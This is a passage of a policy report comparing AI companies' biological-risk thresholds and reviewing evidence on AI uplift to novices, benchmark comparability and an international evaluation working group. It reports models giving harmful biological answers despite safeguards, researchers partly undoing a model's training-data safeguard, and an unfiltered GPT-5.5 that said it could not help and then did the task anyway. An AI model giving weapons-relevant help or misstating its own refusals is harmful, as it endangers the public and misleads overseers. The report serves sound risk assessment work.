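| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no one | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the whole making of a regulated or novel one without human intervention | Halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
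| OpenAI's framework for EU and Californian rules, tiers 2 and 3 | As for High and Critical | As for High and Critical | Release only if the remaining risk is acceptable |

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold and OpenAI's High threshold look almost the same, but CB-1 includes deploying the weapon, while High covers only creating the threat. On a literal reading, a model that helped with production but not release would reach High but not CB-1.

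Companies also measure uplift against different baselines. OpenAI compares what people can do with a model to what they could do with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. For CB-2, Anthropic's baseline is a hypothetical world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. If a team completed 20% of a set of tasks with the tools of 2021, 35% with the models of 2023 and 40% with a new model, the new model would add 20 percentage points on OpenAI's baseline and five on Anthropic's. An official who saw only the word "uplift" could not tell which baseline a company had used.

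The documents differ most on severity. OpenAI's governance framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Its *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For CB-2, Anthropic has in mind consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. An outbreak that killed 500 people would therefore meet only the first of these definitions, and it might not qualify as a high-consequence outcome under the INHR recommendations.

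The governance framework's stated scope includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear "attacks or accidents", but its tiers measure only whether a model can help to create a threat. A model that led an honest researcher into a dangerous mistake could therefore cause the kind of harm the framework covers without reaching a higher tier.

Governments may start from entirely different concerns. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) describes several Chinese initiatives, including the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, as balancing development with safety and addressing the loss of control over AI. These concerns differ from the question of whether a novice could make a weapon. For a joint assessment, Chinese experts should fill in the same four columns from their own government's documents, and Google DeepMind and other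 developers should do so from theirs. A blank cell would be useful because it would show that a government or company had not yet decided the point.

### What a crossed threshold tells a government

Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 model, as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the same classification and protections, according to Anthropic's summary of its tests. In its June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5 and a safeguarded version, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 does not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

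The company reached the same conclusion about a later version, Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of the public evidence, noted that the finding depends heavily on labour-intensive tests. These tests are slow to repeat, which makes it hard for another country's experts to check the result.

OpenAI has applied its High level in biology since July 2025, at first as a precaution because it could not rule out the ability that the level describes. The label does not by itself mean that the ability has been proven, but a government that dismissed it for lack of proof would be ignoring the reason for the precaution.

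Whether a model passes a risk threshold can depend on how its test is scored, as a case from October 2026 shows. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports on GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI supplies only to approved organisations. It has the same weights as the company's main model, GPT-6 Astra, but refuses fewer questions. On a test of hazardous biological knowledge, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and got 78.3% right, while Astra refused 29.2% and got 63.3% right. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, to allow for knowledge that safety training may hide. Scored this way, GPT-Rosalind-6 got 85%, above the company's indicative mark of 80% for High. It passed the marks on three of four tests with this adjustment, and OpenAI kept it at High.

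Companies also rewrite their thresholds. Anthropic (2026) records that it revised its threshold for novel weapons in May to fit the threat better. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database of company policies, the old wording was about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic called the change a clarification. The new test is whether a model can stand in for a world-leading specialist, which is probably harder to satisfy. A model can help a capable team a great deal without replacing its best scientist, and Anthropic's view of Mythos 5 comes close to describing such a model. The same evidence might have put Mythos 5 over the old threshold. OpenAI's definitions may change as well, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was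 rewriting its framework. Joint assessments should therefore give the version and date of any threshold they cite.

### The same finding under three definitions

Suppose testers connect a general-purpose model to an automated laboratory. The system completes every step from design to finished material without human intervention, using a harmless substitute for a known, regulated agent. Someone with an ordinary science degree could start the system, but it offers no useful help with releasing the product.

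Under Anthropic's policy, the finding does not reach CB-2, because the agent is not new. It may reach CB-1, though a strict reader could object that the system doesn't help with deployment. If it reaches CB-1, the company should maintain or improve protections its leading models already have.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the finding appears to reach Critical, since the system completed the whole process for a regulated threat by itself. The company should halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The halt need not last long. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra had reached Critical for cybersecurity and would be released with stronger safeguards.

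OpenAI's governance framework would put the same finding in tier 3 but has no automatic halt. The company has to judge whether its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and write down its reasons. If it decides they do, it may continue development and release the model.

An adviser could therefore tell a minister that the company should keep up its present protections, stop work, or decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and could cite a published policy for each. The disagreement would come from the policies' different definitions rather than from the experiment. Experts can limit this confusion by first recording the finding in neutral terms: who used the system, what it made, how much a person had to do, and what the testers compared it with. They can then list the thresholds the finding meets. They would also have to say whether a result with a harmless substitute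 is likely to hold for the real agent, which none of the three definitions settles.

### A common scale for severity

The nuclear industry rates accidents on a common scale, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which runs from 1 to 7. Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl and Fukushima are both at level 7. A biological version would give governments a short way to tell each other how serious an event is and let them compare a laboratory leak in one country with a suspicious outbreak in another.

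Biological events are harder to grade than releases of radiation. Instruments can measure a release fairly soon, but nobody knows in the first week of an outbreak whether it will infect ten people or ten million. Suppose experts think an event has a 90% chance of causing ten deaths, a 9% chance of causing 10,000 and a 1% chance of causing ten million. On a scale that starts at ten deaths and rises one level with each tenfold increase, the most likely outcome is level 1, the average (about 101,000 deaths) is level 5 and the worst is level 7. Each grade is defensible, so a government that wanted to avoid alarm could choose the lowest.

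It is also hard to decide whether a scale should account for intent. The nuclear scale is for safety and excludes malicious acts. In biology, investigators may not know for months, if ever, whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate. A small deliberate release can also be more worrying than a larger accident, because the person responsible may try again. But if intent raised the grade, a high number would amount to an accusation, so governments would argue over it.

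It would be better to rate each event separately for the harm so far, the plausible worst case, the experts' confidence, the evidence about intent, and AI's role. This would lose the simplicity of a single number, which is much of the nuclear scale's appeal. GovAI's report proposes a more modest first step, a central registry of AI-related biological incidents and near misses with an agreed classification. Governments could classify events without ranking them, and after some years they would have real cases to test a scale on.

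### Signs that the scope has failed

The organisers can test a draft scope before anyone writes an assessment. They might give the same twenty invented findings to teams from two countries and ask each team separately which ones the assessment should cover. If each team included half of them at random, the teams would make the same decision on about ten. Agreement on only eleven or twelve would mean that the scope had given them almost no shared guidance, even if both teams had approved the text. The organisers can usually use the findings on which the teams disagree to identify the wording that needs revision.

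Later problems appear in how people use the document. Officials quote a result about novices to support a claim about states, or a company reports that a model is below a threshold without giving the version. Drafts grow to include every laboratory accident because no one can say why a particular one should be left out. The clearest sign is that experts who have argued for an hour about whether the risk is high give different answers when asked which actor and harm they have in mind.

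## What the evidence shows so far

The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners do dangerous laboratory work comes from one trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial measured how far 153 novices, about half of whom had help from AI, got with the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Their situation was close to that of the actor in many threat models, who has little training and nobody to ask.

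### The laboratory trial

Active Site, a non-profit research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial from June to August 2025. No participant had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main laboratory methods. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. The researchers assigned 76 people at random to use the internet only. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that companies use to catch dangerous requests.

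Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff set goals but gave no instructions, so participants had to work out which materials to ask for. They could try each task as often as they liked. The virus was a harmless one that doctors use in gene therapy.

The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers had registered this measure in advance, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had submitted them. The team lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial ended but before the analysts knew who had used AI.

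Newspapers could fairly report that AI made no significant difference, but the results don't show that it made no difference at all.

### How large an effect the trial could have missed

The AI group's completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the internet group's. The standard error of that difference is √(0.052 × 0.948 ÷ 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 ÷ 76), or about 3.8 points, which gives a 95% interval from −8.8 to +6.1 points. This formula is unreliable when so few people succeed. Newcombe's method, which is better suited to small counts, gives −9.9 to +6.9 points. The data are therefore consistent with AI hindering novices, having no effect, or doubling their chance of success.

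A trial would need many more people to tell these apart. Suppose AI really raised completion from 5% to 10%, and researchers wanted an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. The number needed in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.075 × 0.925) + 0.842 × √(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90)]² ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)²

where 0.075 is the average of the two rates, 1.96 sets the significance level and 0.842 sets the 80% chance. The answer is about 435 people per group, or 870 in all, nearly six times as many as took part. A one-sided test, which looks only for improvement and which Hong and colleagues used, would still need about 340 per group.

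The trial turned out to be too small because the work was much harder than expected. The researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, and 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a gap that large. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) had expected 12% and 27%. In the end, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

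METR (2026), which evaluates AI models and employs one of the trial's authors, puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million. At the same cost per person, a trial with 870 people would cost about $11 million, which governments can afford. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million of public money, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. METR considers the need for skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, since the trial took four people more than a year. Companies released four new leading models during the eight weeks that the trial ran.

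### Signs of a smaller benefit

People with AI did better on some parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. The difference in success was not quite statistically significant. It was significant among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, but that comparison is less reliable because people who leave a trial may differ from those who stay.

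Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial, which also included measuring small volumes of liquid and quantifying RNA. They had not planned this analysis in advance. It suggests that a novice with AI is about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, although the estimated probability of some benefit is about 85%. An average effect larger than 2.6 times looks unlikely for these people, tasks and AI models.

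The 1.4 figure should not be multiplied by itself for each step of a project. The same analysis estimated the effect on the three core tasks together at 1.32, whereas multiplying would give 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4, or about 2.7. The 1.32 is above 1, even though fewer people finished with AI than without it, because the method also uses information from tasks on which more people succeeded.

The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the team's plain-language summary, counts 16 of 17. Either count is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people move through the steps in sequence and a group that starts well will tend to stay ahead.

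The trial was easier in some ways than a real attempt would be, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks and did not ask anyone to combine them into one project. It may also have understated how much AI can help. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, though a photograph of a failing experiment may help a model diagnose the problem. METR says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world.

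Funders of the trial included Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell the models. Each had one representative on the board that authorised publication, but neither controlled the trial's design.

### What the transcripts show

One explanation for the result is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people acquire at the bench and find hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became somewhat less confident in the models, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

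But the models also gave bad advice. In the DNA assembly task, they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI made their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, said the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

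A later study of the participants' conversations gives this second explanation more weight. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* in November 2026 for RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that writes biosecurity tests for AI. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Newer models did better. A mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method of joining them, but a 2026 model got both right.

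The cause of the failures matters because better models can fix bad advice but can do much less about poor manual skill. If wrong answers caused a large share of the failures, the trial's main result may already be out of date. The transcripts aren't enough to establish whether it is, because a novice still has to ask a useful question, recognise a good answer and carry it out. In the trial, people who used AI more did no better at cell culture than people who used it less. Only another trial, with current models, would show whether better advice helps novices complete more of the work.

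### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, report what looks like the opposite result. They gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written and multiple-choice questions, using AI for some tasks and only the internet for others. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer problems, usually one each.

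After adjustment for differences between people and questions, novices answered about 5% of the problems correctly without AI and more than 17% with it. Zhang and colleagues describe AI users as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. A 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives a chance of about 18%, roughly three and a half times the original. The 1.4 from the laboratory trial is a ratio of chances, so comparing it directly with 4.16 would exaggerate the gap between the studies.

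On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about experiments that have gone wrong, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without. Experts without AI scored 22.2%, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had ample time, so the comparison does not prove that AI gives novices a virologist's expertise. On a molecular biology test, experts still scored higher than novices with AI. The models alone usually scored higher than the novices who used them.

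A joint assessment should record the study's weaknesses. Ten people supplied all the answers to the written tests. Everyone knew whether they were using AI, some had experience in writing prompts, and a few found questions from two of the tests online. The summary says that 89.6% of AI users "reported little difficulty" in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards, but the main text says only that they gave no indication of difficulty, which is weaker evidence. Neither kind of evidence replaces a proper safeguard evaluation.

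### How both studies can be right

The first study measured finished laboratory work, and the second measured correct answers. A correct answer helps in the laboratory only if it solves the problem blocking the person's work and the person can act on it.

The advantage of having AI can also shrink as people get more time. Suppose a problem has one right answer, and in any session a novice with the internet has a 5% chance of finding it, while a novice with AI has a 17% chance. After one session, AI makes success 3.4 times as likely. After 39 sessions, 86.5% of the internet group will have found the answer (1 − 0.95³⁹) and 99.9% of the AI group (1 − 0.83³⁹), a ratio of less than 1.2. The example assumes that sessions are independent and that people can tell a wrong answer when they try it, which is often untrue in biology. It still shows how a large advantage on a test can become a small one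 over eight weeks, with AI mostly saving people time.

A result from Zhang and colleagues fits this account. In one long virology problem, the organisers gave every participant the key scientific paper. Participants with AI scored 53.4% and those without it 58.2%, which is no real difference, so AI gave the novices little more once they had the right source. Flaws in the test, including an instruction left out by accident, limit how much one can conclude from it.

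Earlier studies of planning found little effect. Chan and colleagues cite an OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and non-significant benefit, and a RAND exercise that found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without AI. Those studies used older models, so the contrast with Zhang and colleagues' results may reflect progress in AI, but it may also reflect different tasks. Chan and colleagues advise against comparing such estimates directly. They want evaluators to separately measure finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure.

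There is no comparable laboratory trial of experts. METR notes that experts are harder to recruit, that success is harder to define in new work than in an established procedure, and that the experiments would need stricter oversight. An assessment that relied on the two novice studies would therefore provide almost no information about skilled teams, which accounted for most of the expected deaths in the example with 1,000 novices and ten expert groups.

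### AI-designed viruses of bacteria

The closest evidence on expert use comes from work on phages, viruses that infect bacteria. Scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a Californian research centre, used the biological AI models Evo 1 and Evo 2 to write complete phage genomes. Sixteen of the designs produced phages that infected and killed *E. coli*, according to Hindustan Times.

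This was a substantial step because most earlier successes were single proteins, and a virus works only if all its parts work together. The scientists also built and tested the designs, so the result doesn't depend on a computer's prediction. It shows that skilled people with a good laboratory can use AI to write a small, working viral genome.

The scientists started from a known phage, ΦX174, whose genome has only about 5,400 letters, compared with about 30,000 for the virus that causes COVID-19. Chan and colleagues call the new phages substantially novel, but they also cite later work that found the working genomes from Evo 2 stayed within a narrow range around natural ones. On that evidence, AI can write variations on a small, well-studied virus, but this is some way from inventing a new kind.

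A phage is also much easier to test than a human pathogen. Scientists can add a design to bacteria, see whether the bacteria die, and discard the failures. They have no quick and safe way to learn whether a new virus would infect people, pass between them and resist their immune systems, so a designer would have to rely on predictions about the traits that are hardest to predict.

Evo 2 was poorly suited to human viruses partly because its developers left such viruses out of its training data as a safeguard. Chan and colleagues describe later work in which other researchers undid some of that protection and obtained a modest ability. The model's weakness is therefore less reassuring than commonly assumed, because the safeguard can be partly undone and developers elsewhere may not adopt it.

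As of September 2026, Chan and colleagues knew of no published study in which anyone had used AI to design a new human pathogen and confirmed in a laboratory that it worked. A joint assessment should state this plainly and add that responsible scientists would not attempt the experiment. Under the INHR recommendations, government testers should also avoid it. The absence of a published case is therefore to be expected even if designing such a pathogen with AI is possible.

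### Tests of newer models

Current models do very well on written tests. The Hindustan Times article on bioterrorism reports that the latest models score between 55% and 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test without human help, about as well as teams of top virologists. It also reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found in December 2025 that major models could reliably write procedures for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. Companies could use such tests to rule out a danger when models scored below experts, but METR points out that this argument no longer works. A high score doesn't settle whether the danger is real, since the laboratory trial shows that high scores may lead to little in practice.

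Tests of agents come closer to real work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on computer-based tasks such as designing DNA fragments and writing instructions for laboratory robots, and every agent in the study beat the median human expert. The study also included the three successful robot experiments that Chan and colleagues describe. A person had to run the model's instructions and show it the error messages, and the model then corrected its mistakes. The model did better in these experiments than in simulation, perhaps because it didn't always check its own work in simulation. Digital tests can therefore underestimate performance as well as overestimate it. But three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%.

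Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that agents could begin to operate specialist biological software. They recommend more tests of whether agents can also use it to design things.

Companies' tests of their own models need to be interpreted carefully. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that the developer ran before releasing the weights of its model, Beam. Novices wrote plans for reconstructing a virus, using either Beam or Kimi K3, a Chinese model that is already available. The plans were scored on the 14 elements needed to succeed. The average score was 6.6 with Kimi K3 and 0.4 with Beam, but the sample was small and one participant's score was far from the rest.

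Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the evidence doesn't support so broad a claim. Comparing two models can suggest that one adds little to the danger the other already poses, which is relevant to a release decision, but it cannot show how much either helps novices beyond what they can find on the internet. The small sample also makes the result uncertain, yet the company treated it as reassuring. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

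*An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026), a July paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, is more alarming. Researchers there tested 14 American and Chinese models and report that many gave harmful biological answers despite their safeguards. One model also produced viral sequences, some of which prediction software rated as potentially dangerous.

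The paper contradicts itself on the most important point, which is whether the researchers physically made any of their designs. In the abstract, they say they showed that selected designs "can be physically realized under controlled experimental settings". In the introduction, they say they did not carry out physical synthesis, for biosafety reasons. The two statements might refer to different designs, but the introduction presents the laboratory work as a single case study. Until the researchers explain the discrepancy, a joint assessment should use the paper as evidence about safeguards and computer predictions, not as proof that anyone made a dangerous product. Even if the researchers did make a viral protein, it would be far from a working virus.

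The paper also matters to governments because a leading Chinese laboratory tested models from both countries and described AI-enabled biological misuse as a near-term threat to global security. This makes it harder to argue that only Western experts worry about the subject, although it doesn't commit Beijing to anything.

### Cases of apparent misuse

Tests measure what people could do with AI, and companies' records show what some users have tried to do. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases of apparent biological misuse, and Google has described one. Both companies are rightly cautious about what the users intended, because a vaccine researcher, a curious student and an attacker may ask similar questions, and the company sees the conversation but not the person's laboratory or plans.

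Outsiders cannot check these accounts because the conversations and user details are private, and publishing them could spread hazardous information or expose an innocent person. Readers also cannot tell how many other conversations the companies examined or how they chose which to describe. The companies have mixed motives too, since a case can suggest both that their monitoring works and that their product is dangerous.

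Even a very good filter will mostly flag harmless people when attackers are rare. Suppose ten million people ask a model about biology in a year and 20 of them mean harm. A filter that flags 95% of the attackers and only one in 10,000 of the other users will flag 19 attackers and about 1,000 harmless people. Staff then have to read the flagged conversations to find the 19, and users' intent may never become clear.

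The six cases don't show how common misuse is. Anthropic and Google monitor only their own services, and people who download an open model can use it without the developer seeing what they do. One company may report more cases than another because it has more users, different filters or a greater willingness to publish. The cases give experts some reason to treat misuse as more than hypothetical, but they don't show that AI gave anyone uplift. A suspicious request may fail, or may produce only what the user could have found elsewhere.

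### Why biologists disagree

Biologists who think the risk is overstated stress that having instructions is far from having a working virus. According to the Hindustan Times article on bioterrorism, Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, says that making a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping. An experimenter has to understand why a delicate procedure failed and change it next time. Other scientists worry that exaggerating the risk could lead to tight limits on biology, which could slow the search for medicines.

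Companies take a similar position when critics show them alarming chatbot answers. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by the New York Times, says that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic described the answers as public information that does not enable real harm. The companies have a commercial interest in that view, though some sceptics suspect them of exaggerating AI's dangers instead. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina asked whether recent warnings about AI in general were accurate or hype before a stock-market listing, and wrote that she didn't know.

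Some scientists interviewed by The New York Times think the risk is understated. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford who tests models for AI companies, said a chatbot had given him ideas about an attack that he had not thought to ask for. The company then added safeguards, which he considered insufficient. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, said some chatbots combined scientific knowledge with strategic planning. Experienced scientists are well placed to judge whether an answer is sound, but less able to judge what a novice could do with it, because they already know which parts to trust.

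SecureBio's scientists more directly challenge the idea that tacit knowledge is a barrier to misuse. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak, draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. Chan and colleagues cite a related analysis arguing that current models could accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from DNA bought from a supplier. SecureBio also wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, helped to run the computer-based study and analysed the trial's transcripts. Its staff know the evidence unusually well, but an assessment that cited the paper, the test, the study and the transcript analysis as separate support would count the same group several times.

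The laboratory trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow human cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it depends on practical technique. This result favours Jia and colleagues. Most participants failed at DNA assembly and virus production, which favours Imperiale. In the internet group, 6.6% finished, which may be worrying or reassuring depending on what one expected. A few beginners can therefore do this work in eight weeks without AI, in a laboratory that someone else has stocked.

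The dispute is therefore partly about facts that a new trial could establish and partly about which people to worry about. If current models raised completion by 15 percentage points, the gap METR uses as an example, it would be hard to maintain that AI cannot help in the lab. If they had no effect in a trial with 870 people, SecureBio's explanation that bad advice was to blame would look weak. Neither result would address the concerns of someone worried mainly about trained biologists.

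Forecasts suggest that even a striking result would have a limited effect on opinion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently think other obstacles would remain, such as the difficulty of obtaining materials or a lack of intent to cause an outbreak.

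When the Forecasting Research Institute showed respondents the actual results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range. METR says several people lowered theirs somewhat. This is encouraging for the hope that governments can reach a common picture by studying the same evidence. But the result doesn't show how much of the agreement came from the evidence, because people also tend to move towards the group when they see what others think.

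### What each kind of evidence supports

| Evidence | What it supports | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial of novices | Mid-2025 models did not transform what beginners could do; a modest benefit is likely | Whether AI doubles a low completion rate; the effect of current models; help for experts |
| Transcripts from that trial | Bad advice was one of the obstacles, and newer models give better advice | Whether better advice would lead to more finished work |
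| Novices at a computer | AI greatly improves beginners' answers to hard biology questions | Whether they could carry the answers out |
| AI-designed phages | Skilled scientists can use AI to write a small, working viral genome | Whether anyone could do the same for a virus that spreads among people |
| Tests of models and agents | Current models match or beat experts on many written and digital tasks | How much a person gains, and whether most digital results hold in a laboratory |
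| Shanghai early-warning paper | Safeguards on many leading models can fail | Whether the designs work, or whether anyone made them |
| Anthropic's and Google's cases | Some users behave in ways that worry the companies | Intent, uplift and how common misuse is |
| Experts' opinions | Which obstacles are worth testing next | The size of the risk, since experts read the same results differently |

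## Making test results comparable across countries

Much of the evidence about the newest models is a percentage score on a test, and that score depends on the testers as well as the model. In autumn 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes gave the same model, Llama-3.1 405B, the same school maths problems. Singapore's testers measured a score of 89.9% and the Americans measured 96.4%. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the teams compared their code and records and traced the gap to two small differences, in how their software read the model's answers and in the limits they had set on length. After the correction, Singapore's score was 96.2%.

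The institutes also got different scores on a reading test: 73.3% in Britain, 77.5% in Singapore and 82.7% in the United States. This time the gap came from a difference in method, not a mistake. The American institute had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving its instructions, so its score was closer to the best the model could do. The British score was probably closer to what a casual user would get. Anyone who compares two countries' tests of dangerous biology needs to know whether a gap comes from an error, a difference in method or the model itself.

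### The system and the procedure

NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* treats a test result as a description of how a particular system performed under a particular procedure. The system is the model together with its standing instructions, tools, safeguards and reasoning effort (how much work it does on a problem before answering). The procedure covers the tasks, the evaluator's access to the model, the effort to draw out its best performance, the scoring and the baseline for comparison. Altering any of these can change the score, even when the developer has released nothing new. Reasoning effort matters enough that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 showed a curve across effort levels instead of a single score.

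The format of a test's answers can completely hide progress between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) discusses a virology test that OpenAI gave to its models o1 and the newer o3. Both scored 59% when they had to pick one right answer per question. SecureBio, which wrote the test, later used slightly different questions and required both models to pick every right answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The second format is harder partly because guessing helps less. With five options, a guesser finds a single right answer 20% of the time, but sorts all five into right and wrong only about 3% of the time (1 in 32).

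Safeguards complicate scoring because testers have to decide how to count a model's refusals. When SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-5.5 with the biology filter off, the model sometimes said it could not help and then completed part or all of the task anyway. Claude Opus 4, an older Anthropic model, refused more than 90% of the questions in another SecureBio test. It did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered, but a score on so few questions is weak evidence of how it would do on the whole test.

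### Three kinds of study

A capability evaluation measures how well a system performs specified tasks. If the systems and test procedures are comparable, it can show whether a new model does better than an old one. It can help to rule out an ability only if the test was sensitive enough to detect that ability and the testers elicited the system's best performance. A high score does not establish that a person would achieve more with the model than without it.

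A safeguard evaluation tests whether the controls around a model prevent or limit harmful help. The result applies to one version under one set of conditions, and it cannot show that the underlying model is unable to give that help. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a sensitive design task that the version OpenAI planned to launch refused outright, while a version without safeguards set a new record on it. An official who saw only the refusal might think the model couldn't do the task, and one who saw only the record might think any customer could get the same help.

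An uplift study compares people who have access to AI with people who do not, as the laboratory trial of 153 novices did. Of the three kinds of study, it comes closest to measuring what governments want to know. But its result applies only to the participants, tasks and models tested, and a small study can miss a large effect.

None of the three directly measures biological risk, so experts have to use a threat model to connect a result to risk. NTI suggests that evidence a system can diagnose failed experiments may matter more than a high score on a knowledge test if its help would let someone complete a step they otherwise could not.

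### The NTI and Concordia AI working group

In August 2026 NTI and Concordia AI, one of the Chinese endorsers of the INHR recommendations, announced a working group on these problems. It meets through the AIxBio Global Forum, with technical input from SecureBio. Its participants come from organisations that develop or run biological tests of AI in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. In October 2024 experts at the Forum had asked for standardised evaluation, according to Nikki Teran, a consultant writing for NTI. Evaluators in the four places have since developed their methods in parallel, many with little technical contact.

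The group covers general-purpose models, biological AI models and the two used together. It concentrates on deliberate misuse, so it will probably do little for the accidents that GovAI wants assessments to include. It will not run or certify tests, audit companies' safety policies or make release decisions for anyone. It has four lines of work:

1. Comparability: participants will go through published evaluations and work out which settings testers must hold constant and which differences they only need to report. Where two results cannot support a comparison, the group will say so and name the study that would be needed.
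2. Relevance to risk: they will match tests to published threat models, look for terms without a shared definition, and separate AI that helps beginners from AI that extends what capable people can do.
3. Validity: they will examine whether tasks measure the intended ability, whether scores hold steady across repeated runs and graders, and how capability results relate to uplift studies.
4. Use in decisions: they will specify what more an official or company needs to know before acting on each kind of finding.

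The group also plans a research agenda, a classification of evaluations and a common reporting template. The template will have fields for the objective, system, procedure, results, assumptions, uncertainty, limitations and the decision the test should inform. Much of the template already exists for one type of test. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 reporting criteria for chemical and biological question sets after consulting 23 experts. They also ask developers to state what result would rule a dangerous ability in or out, which NTI's list of fields does not mention. STREAM rates only the reporting, so a bad test can score well if the developer describes it fully.

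The most original plan is an exercise in which participants will interpret one finding, published or invented, and apply it to decisions about safeguards, deployment and release. Where they disagree, the group will work out whether they read the evidence differently, assumed different attackers and conditions of use, or applied different thresholds. In the earlier example of an automated laboratory, the disagreement came from different thresholds, so more testing would not have resolved it.

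### The rule on public information

Participants may present or discuss only information that is already lawfully public, and their analysis must stay general. They may not share exact prompts, ways around safeguards or the weaknesses of particular models. NTI invites the participants and does not publish their names. Meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

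The rule makes the group possible because employees of Chinese laboratories and American companies can discuss methods without negotiating what each may reveal, and they have little reason to suspect each other of collecting secrets. The discussion should also create few information hazards. Outsiders can look up the evidence behind the group's conclusions, but without a list of members, they cannot tell whether the main Chinese developers take part.

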